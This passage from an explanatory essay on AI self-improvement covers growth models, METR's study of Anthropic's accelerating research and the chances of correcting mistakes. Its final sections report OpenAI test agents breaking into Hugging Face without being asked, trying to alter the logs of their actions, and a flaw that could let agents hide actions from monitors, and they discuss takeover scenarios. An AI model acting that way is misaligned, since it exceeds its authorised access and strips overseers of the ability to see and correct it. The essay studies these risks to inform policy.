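His main addition is the generation time, which is how long one pass through the loop takes. The basic model assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a company may have to finish designing and training a new model before that model can do any research.

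With *r* set to 2, the table compares efficiency, relative to the start, under the smooth equation and at a company that gives its AI researchers a new model every three months. Between releases, the researchers work at a constant rate.

| Month | Improvements help at once | New model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 68 | 12 |
| 21 | Infinite since month 20.5 | 28 |
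| 24 | | 88 |
| 27 | | 500 |
| 30 | | 9,100 |

The company's AI never becomes infinitely efficient, because it completes a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a blow-up requires capability to keep growing without limit from round to round, and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, would all fit into two years, but the total length of rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on grows without limit.

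An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff met both conditions. He imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster at a time when their speed doubled every two years. After the first doubling, the AI researchers would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the rounds could keep getting shorter indefinitely. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the model good at research, and repeated redesigns would soon stop helping. Better training takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

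He therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, continue exponentially at a much faster rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit. The software's design, a lack of training data or the system's growing complexity might set that limit, and it might be far below the best intelligence that physics allows.

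This is a strong objection to the infinity but a weak one to a hard takeoff. In the table, waiting three months for each model delays the thousandfold mark by less than a year, and even with that wait, efficiency rises about 750-fold between months 18 and 30. Ord also points out that automated research could be dangerous without accelerating. If automation made research ten times faster and kept it there, a decade of progress would happen every year.

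Ord's analysis also makes any acceleration harder to interpret. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never produce a blow-up even if the pattern continued. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a blow-up is coming, because returns could improve or worsen later. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the rounds are shortening.

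Another difficulty is that *A* measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A thousandfold rise is equivalent to having a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". Considering only efficiency may understate what could happen, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But Ord doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make current kinds of AI good at work that can't be scored automatically.

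### How far effort can replace computing power

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If they have a million ideas but can test only ten at a time, more researchers won't help much. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Giving effort and computing power equal weight, a standard formula is

research output = [½ × effort^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

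When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of effort and computing power. Noahpinion quotes Patel's estimate that an AI researcher, working at ten times human speed without a break, would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human. Suppose a company replaces its human researchers with AI ones, one for one, so that effort rises 50-fold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The last column also assumes a hundred times as many researchers.

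| How easily effort replaces computing power | σ | Output with 50 times the effort | Output with 5,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Moderately | 1 | 7 times | 71 times |
| Easily | 2 | 16 times | About 1,300 times |

If σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers without adding computing power can at most double the speed of research. If σ is 2, a shortage of chips slows the loop but doesn't stop it. The data are too patchy to show which value is closest to the truth, and σ could change as researchers find new ways of working.

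Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could partly get around the shortage of computing power. When software becomes twice as efficient, an experiment of a given kind needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Careful researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and end the experiment as soon as they have the answer.

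These replies work only if small experiments remain informative. Some methods may show their value only in the largest models, and testing them at that scale would still occupy most of the company's chips. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that each increase in computing power may have given past researchers a fresh supply of easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, that supply would run out.

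The stock of chips need not stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two more loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Eth and Davidson report that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think these figures may be too high. By the rule for *r*, either figure would be more than enough for acceleration. But a new chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips, so each round takes much longer than a change to software.

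### Training time, teamwork and new ideas

Training is the other obvious source of delay, since a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, they could shorten a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If every run were shorter than the last, training would delay an explosion without preventing it. Ord's argument about a minimum generation time is more convincing, because companies can keep shortening runs only while they find more efficiency gains. But even a minimum of 20 days would allow 18 training runs a year.

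Each added researcher also contributes less when researchers duplicate one another's work. In the growth model Ord describes, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, *r* equals λ/β, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

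Suppose β is 0.8. If researchers never got in one another's way, λ would be 1 and *r* would be 1.25, enough for progress to accelerate. If doubling the team raised its output by only 52 percent, λ would be 0.6 and *r* would be 0.75. Progress would slow down, even though ideas were no harder to find than in the first case.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks teamwork among AI agents is a serious weakness in the case for an intelligence explosion. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* concludes from experiments with parallel agents that adding more of them helps to solve many problems quickly but helps much less with harder problems, where the benefit may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data. OpenAI's crediting of 10,000 agents with settling the Navier-Stokes question fits poorly with his conclusion, although it doesn't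 show how well a hundred would have done.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar conclusion, predicting more repetition and wasted work as companies add agents and computing power. Both arguments concern today's agents. Better agents might divide work more sensibly, and AI researchers could study how to achieve this, though it would be one more thing they had to improve.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) looks at work that AI can't take over because it requires new decisions. The speedup follows Amdahl's law from computer science, as it does for partly automated research. If people must make 5 percent of the decisions, even a million agents speed up the work only 20-fold.

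Automatic checking is of limited help because a test can show that a design is wrong without showing what the right design would be. Liang therefore expects AI to be much better at using existing knowledge than at frontier research, and expects human effort to grow in proportion to the size of the task as long as people must make any of the decisions.

Liang's model is useful for thinking about companies where people direct the agents, but it assumes the most important limit, that people must make the new decisions. It also assumes that agents do not learn during a task. Liang says the framework is most likely to fail if AI can learn as it works, and excludes AI that pursues its own goals. If AI could make the new decisions itself, the human bottleneck would disappear. Some steps would still have to wait for others, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can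 design the next.

A shortage of training data could also slow the loop. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI can generate large numbers of maths and programming problems and keep the ones whose answers check out. It can also practise in simulated environments, as AlphaZero did. Neither method works as well for subjects where a computer can't recognise a good answer. To master those subjects quickly, AI would probably have to learn from far fewer examples than it does now, which may require a new kind of method.

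### Why the models disagree

In a July note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR (2026) breaks the loop into links and asks whether together they are strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. METR lists many ways in which an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI's gains in research don't carry over to other work. It still concludes that nobody can rule out a substantial acceleration.

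One poorly known link is enough to justify this modest conclusion. As an invented example, suppose that making a model 10 percent more capable speeds up algorithmic research by *x* percent, and that each 1 percent of extra speed eventually makes the next model 0.5 percent more capable. The gains sustain themselves if *x* is more than 20 and die away if it is less. Someone who knew only that *x* was between 5 and 50 couldn't tell which would happen, even if the 0.5 percent figure had been measured precisely.

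The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

As new ideas get harder to find, *r* falls, but the doubling table shows that this doesn't by itself put it below 1. An explosion is therefore still possible when each improvement takes more work than the last, unless the work required grows faster than AI's ability to do it. Past spending also includes chips and the salaries of human researchers, whose numbers don't double automatically when software improves.

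Naam gives the most definite estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* In September 2026, he calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without people eventually, but he thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He says he could be wrong, as other forecasters have been when they underestimated AI.

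If, as in the nuclear reactor comparison, a self-sustaining loop returns each gain in full, a loop between a tenth and a fifth as strong would return 10 to 20 percent of it. An improvement worth 100 points would lead to another worth 10 to 20, then to smaller ones, and the total would level off at between 111 and 125. AI would progress somewhat faster, but the loop would not sustain itself.

Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of its models' performance on real research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded without human help 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, could match that success rate on tasks of about four hours. The benchmark tasks differ from the research tasks, as Naam points out, but a 16-fold gap is a good reason not to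 treat benchmark results as forecasts of research ability.

The gap is better evidence about when full automation will begin than about what would follow. While people do an essential part of the work, they slow the whole loop, so it should look weak even if *r* is 2. In his stronger claim, Naam assumes that the diminishing returns visible today will persist when AI does all the research. The next section examines METR's later study of Anthropic, which bears on how much AI already contributes.

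Each conclusion depends heavily on one assumption:

| Source | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Past returns to human research are a rough guide to AI research on fixed chips | An explosion is fairly likely |
| Ord | No round of improvement can become arbitrarily short | Growth may be extremely fast, but a blow-up is unlikely |
| Liang | New decisions continue to need people | AI multiplies human output without replacing it |
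| METR | The effect of capability on algorithmic progress could be large or small | Nobody can rule out a substantial acceleration |
| Garicano and Imas | The rising cost of progress reflects ideas that are getting harder to find | An explosion is less likely |
| Naam | Today's diminishing returns persist under full automation | The loop is too weak to sustain itself |

Naam disagrees most directly with Eth and Davidson, since both sides consider AI that does all the research. Much of Eth and Davidson's confidence comes from raising their estimate of *r* to account for new abilities and improvements made after training. Naam expects diminishing returns at every stage. The best test would be to hold computing power constant and measure how much AI improves as AI does more of the research. No company has published such an experiment.

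Even a reliable value of *r* wouldn't be enough to tell whether a takeoff would be hard or soft, because nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If it takes only three, with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, AI would reach superintelligence in about four months, although each doubling would take longer than the last. If it takes thirty, with an *r* of 1.1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the process would last about seven years, even though progress would accelerate throughout.

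## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

Until late 2026, nearly all figures for how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. On 5 November, METR published an outside study of one of them, Anthropic. METR's researchers went through the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

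### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training and of spending on AI agents, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

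METR gives a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for capability itself, as opposed to the index. This judgement concerns "well-specified tasks" and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, most of the project's staff settled on about two, but the team still disagreed and was unsure how far the acceleration extended to broader, vaguer work. METR had reason to be surprised by the result, because progress depends heavily on computing power and research has diminishing returns, so a marked acceleration would probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast.

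The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These internal models don't fit the view that progress took a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and then continued at its old pace. Zvi points out that one could argue for that view from the public models alone.

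Epoch's index of public models shows no such doubling and has stayed close to its recent trend. Anthropic's unreleased models could explain part of the difference. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its own rate could double without the whole field moving much faster.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that they relied on missing material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw everything were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

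Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

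### What caused the acceleration

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Only faster growth would matter here, since steady growth would have raised the index in both periods.

Suppose each tripling of training compute adds five points to the index. If compute triples every year, it adds five points a year both before and after October 2025, so it can't explain a rise from 10 points a year to 19. For compute alone to add the extra nine points, it would have had to grow about 22-fold a year after that. These numbers are invented, but a change that large would be hard to miss in a company's records.

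In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos Preview's high scores might be a fluke, that Anthropic might be catching up, or that the model might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep increasing at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. The later models make a fluke less likely. Catching up is still a possible explanation, and METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

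METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR is very uncertain about that number. That would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the index, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The share matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company seems to have crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". In April, Anthropic assessed whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. A factor of 1.7 would fall short of that, but METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached it.

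### Code, people, research and capability

Other figures are much higher than 1.9, mostly because they measure something else. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

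Employees' own estimates have risen even faster. The Decoder reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought this was somewhat too high. By October, employees using the most capable internal model put their average gain at about twelvefold. That figure came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

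People are also bad at judging such gains. In an early-2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. The tools have improved a lot since then, and some of the error came from inexperience with them. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

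Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out personal productivity from the code instead of asking people. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model,

researcher's output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or 2.8 times the output.

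One objection is that extra code may be of little use unless researchers also have more ideas and run more experiments. Kwa tested this by varying σ, which measures how easily code and other work can substitute for each other.

| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
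| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is of little use by itself, researchers should move time from coding to other work, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding 23 times faster. If code can easily replace other work, they should code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The column's stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

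The model is much more sensitive to the value of the code. In METR's trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI, though this central estimate is shaky. Correcting for that reduces the eightfold rise to a factor of 4.4, and the gain in output to a factor of around two. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues had diagrammed all the dependencies in a project, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5, but says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and that Claude, not a second person, checked the mathematics.

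The earlier study of GitHub developers is a reason for a lower estimate. By Kwa's formula, the eightfold rise in code in that study would mean almost three times the output, but releases rose only 30 percent. Releasing software isn't the same as doing research, but the gap shows that lines of code may be a poor measure of finished work.

Research also needs computing power, so a company doesn't speed up as much as its researchers do. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

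research speed = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which happens to match METR's guess about AI's contribution. A twelvefold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with an index growing only 1.9 times as fast as before. The match is mildly reassuring, but the exponents in this calculation are guesses, and faster research may not raise the index in proportion.

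Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up research have risen quickly. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling, and in August its public risk report put the gain at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

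| Quantity | Increase | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8 times | Company records | Ignores what the code is worth |
| Personal productivity | 12 times | Staff polls | People misjudge their own speed |
| Personal productivity | About 2.5 times | Model based on code output | Assumes most of the new code is useful |
| Speed of research | Just under 2 times | Anthropic's private estimate | Method not public |
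| Growth in capability | 1.9 times | Benchmark index | Covers mainly tasks that are easy to check |

### Benchmarks and practical work

A model can do well on benchmarks and still produce work that nobody would use. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether AI has fixed real faults in open-source programs. METR's *Notes* summarise a check in which maintainers of such programs reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected about half of them.

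A gap between passing and usable solutions doesn't by itself undermine METR's finding about Anthropic. If half of all passing solutions had always been unusable, useful work would have grown at the same rate as the scores. The scores would exaggerate the acceleration only if the gap were widening, for instance because developers increasingly trained their models on tasks that a computer can mark.

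OpenAI's records of real research tasks suggest this could be happening. Naam, who found the 16-fold gap between those records and benchmark forecasts, reads the success rate on the real tasks as roughly flat over the first seven months of 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising. This is the best evidence against a large acceleration in research ability, but it comes from OpenAI rather than Anthropic and ends before Anthropic had trained most of the models behind METR's estimate. METR also warns of an error in the other direction, because AECI has sometimes risen less than the models' practical effects have.

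Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude "leads" seems a more direct measure of practical work, though leading work under supervision still falls short of doing it alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and even linear growth at that rate would bring it to half by early 2027. But the last part of the work may be much harder to automate than the first, and we can't tell how much harder from six months of self-assessed data.

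### A faster trend or an explosion

If the rate of progress doubles and then holds steady, the trend is faster, but an explosion would require the rate to keep rising. METR's central estimate is an average since October 2025, so it fits both patterns.

The table below shows two invented continuations for an index that used to gain 10 points a year and has just gained 19. In the middle column, the index keeps gaining 19 points a year. In the last column, each half-year's gain is 40 percent larger than the one before.

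| Years since the change | Old trend | Faster trend | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 38 | 56 |
| 3 | 30 | 57 | 129 |

The two faster paths, one steady and one accelerating, both gain about 19 points in the first year. The steady index gains 9.5 points in each half, while the accelerating one gains about 8 and then 11. That difference would probably be very hard to detect, because METR's confidence interval on this scale runs from 15 to 28 points a year. After another year, the accelerating index would be 18 points ahead, and the two paths would be easy to tell apart.

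METR saw some signs that growth rates had risen again recently, and it considers the risk of a still faster acceleration significant. It found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that finding, because its view of these limits changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding from the public version.

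Further acceleration could also come from growth in computing power, which Kwa says is tripling every year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as fast, by Greenblatt's formula. AI's help would only double the speed, and the extra computing power would account for the rest.

The doubled rate is therefore good evidence of a faster trend but only weak evidence of an explosion. It shows that better AI can already speed up research, which is one necessary part of the feedback loop behind an explosion. But progress would also speed up for a time if the loop were too weak to sustain itself, as Naam believes it is now. The models in the previous section give different predictions for what happens once people stop doing an essential part of the work, which hasn't yet happened at Anthropic.

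### How forecasts moved

METR's study persuaded several forecasters that automation would come sooner. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The group defines this as an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researchers faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies.

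According to METR, Kwa used a simple model in February to estimate that 99 percent of AI research and development would be automated around 2032. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make further progress in machine learning by March 2028, though this is a company's goal rather than a neutral forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, expected it in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered the survey in April and May, before METR began its work at Anthropic.

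These definitions explain part of the gap, since an AI could surpass every AI researcher and still be a poor lawyer or teacher. But Lifland's date and the panel's could both be right only if many copies of such an AI, working on better AI, still needed about twenty years to master the remaining professions. That could happen if returns to automated research were low or if those professions required skills that AI could learn only through long real-world practice.

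## Whether there would be warning and time to correct mistakes

People have made ordinary software safer largely by releasing it, seeing how it fails and fixing it. This works only if they notice the failures, survive them and finish the fixes before much more goes wrong. The CrowdStrike failure met all three conditions, because millions of computers visibly crashed and nearly all of them were working again within a week. How well these conditions would hold for AI depends on how its capability rises.

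| Path | Would people notice failures? | Would they survive them? | Could they finish repairs in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Only minor ones, in much weaker AI | Perhaps not the first serious one | Probably not |
| Fast, continuous rise | Yes, if companies disclose them | Probably, at first | Less and less often |
| Slow spread | Usually | Usually | Usually |

After a sudden jump, the first serious failure might be irreversible. A developer could have fixed every known fault in its chatbots and still know very little about how a superintelligence would behave. A fast but continuous rise would produce many earlier failures, but new ones could appear before anyone had dealt with the old ones. If AI spreads slowly, the main danger is gradual harm that makes somebody money, because people may see it and still not act.

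AI may also speed up failures more than repairs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare computer security with biology. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could design both viruses and vaccines quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and transport a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

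Early failures may happen where outsiders can't see them. Of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use.

### Whether one project could outrun the world

Competitors with similar AI could help to detect or resist a dangerous system, so the size of the leader's advantage matters too. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this from the start of their 2008 debate, whose posts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In one post, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which builds tools that improve one another and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He warned that such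 bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a secretive company would have to find most of them alone.

According to Hanson, the best competitor's margin grows when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when firms share technical standards and when they need one another's products. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

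Yudkowsky agreed with the list but put the most weight on cumulative advantage and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's group didn't. He added that many people can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs out of them. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

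So far the leading companies have stayed close together, as Hanson would expect. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the American ones are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But people still do an essential part of the research, so the companies' closeness doesn't test what Yudkowsky was worried about. Hanson's point about firms needing one another is also weakest for the fastest kind of takeoff. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms, while one that also required new factories would spread it more widely.

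### What a four-month lead is worth

According to Chan and colleagues, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal forty months of progress at today's pace.

The table shows how the gap between leader and follower would grow. It measures progress in months at today's pace, counting from the follower's position at the moment the leader speeds up tenfold. The follower also speeds up tenfold once it reaches the level at which the leader did.

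| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| 8 | 84 | 44 | 40 |

The follower is never more than four months behind on the calendar, but by month four the capability gap equals forty months of progress at the original pace. That is almost as long as the time between GPT-4 and Astra, so the follower could be defending itself with the equivalent of GPT-4 against the equivalent of Astra. If the follower never sped up, the gap would reach 76 months by month eight.

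Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become roughly ten times faster in the first year and a half after AI takes over all AI research. They start with software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. Using averages from three areas of AI research, they estimate that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, a year's progress at today's pace would take around five weeks.

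These averages imply that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, but in the growth model Ord describes, output can at most double. With that limit and the same *r* of about 1.4, reaching a tenfold pace would take nearly two years. The calculation also leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and in two of the three areas, plausible values of *r* extend below 1, where progress would slow down.

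Epoch's four-month estimate probably understates the lead that matters, because it is based on released models. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, a competitor four months behind the public version is seven months behind. METR's evidence on Anthropic's unreleased models shows that this happens in practice. However, a rival that stole a copy of the leader's model would close the gap at once.

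### The attack on Hugging Face as a warning

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents was a failure that people noticed and survived. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) and Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

| July 2026 | Event |
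|---|---|
| 5 | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face reports an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had a warning almost a week before the attack, but its repairs didn't prevent it. OpenAI detected the attack eight days after it began, and three days after the victim had disclosed it publicly. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, it would make as much progress in those eight days as it now makes in 80.

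OpenAI promised stricter isolation, tighter access controls and more monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI estimates that the extra monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

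In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI tested its defences with teams of agents, which found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October with no live internet access. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. The September escape was smaller than the July attack, so repairs made after July may have helped, but OpenAI still needed a second warning within about two months.

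People drew different lessons from the July attack. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a failure of security practice, not evidence of what AI can do. Engineers have struggled with programs escaping from isolated environments for more than 30 years, and they now plan on the assumption that it will happen. Horatau says OpenAI did not plan this way. By contrast, Christiano argues in the lectures he published with Wiblin that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

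Both could be right. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined a break-in nobody had asked for. Better isolation makes sense either way, though one incident can't show whether it would contain more capable agents. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. If a future AI succeeded in doing this, its developers might never see the warning.

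### Acting before an explosion begins

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because once one is under way, progress would outpace normal policymaking. Their paper, published in September 2026, has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Infocom notes that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

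They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they supervise AI used in important research decisions. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They also want governments to make emergency plans and to develop ways to slow or stop particular research runs and check whether other countries are keeping to agreements. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists a speed limit on capability growth as one option.

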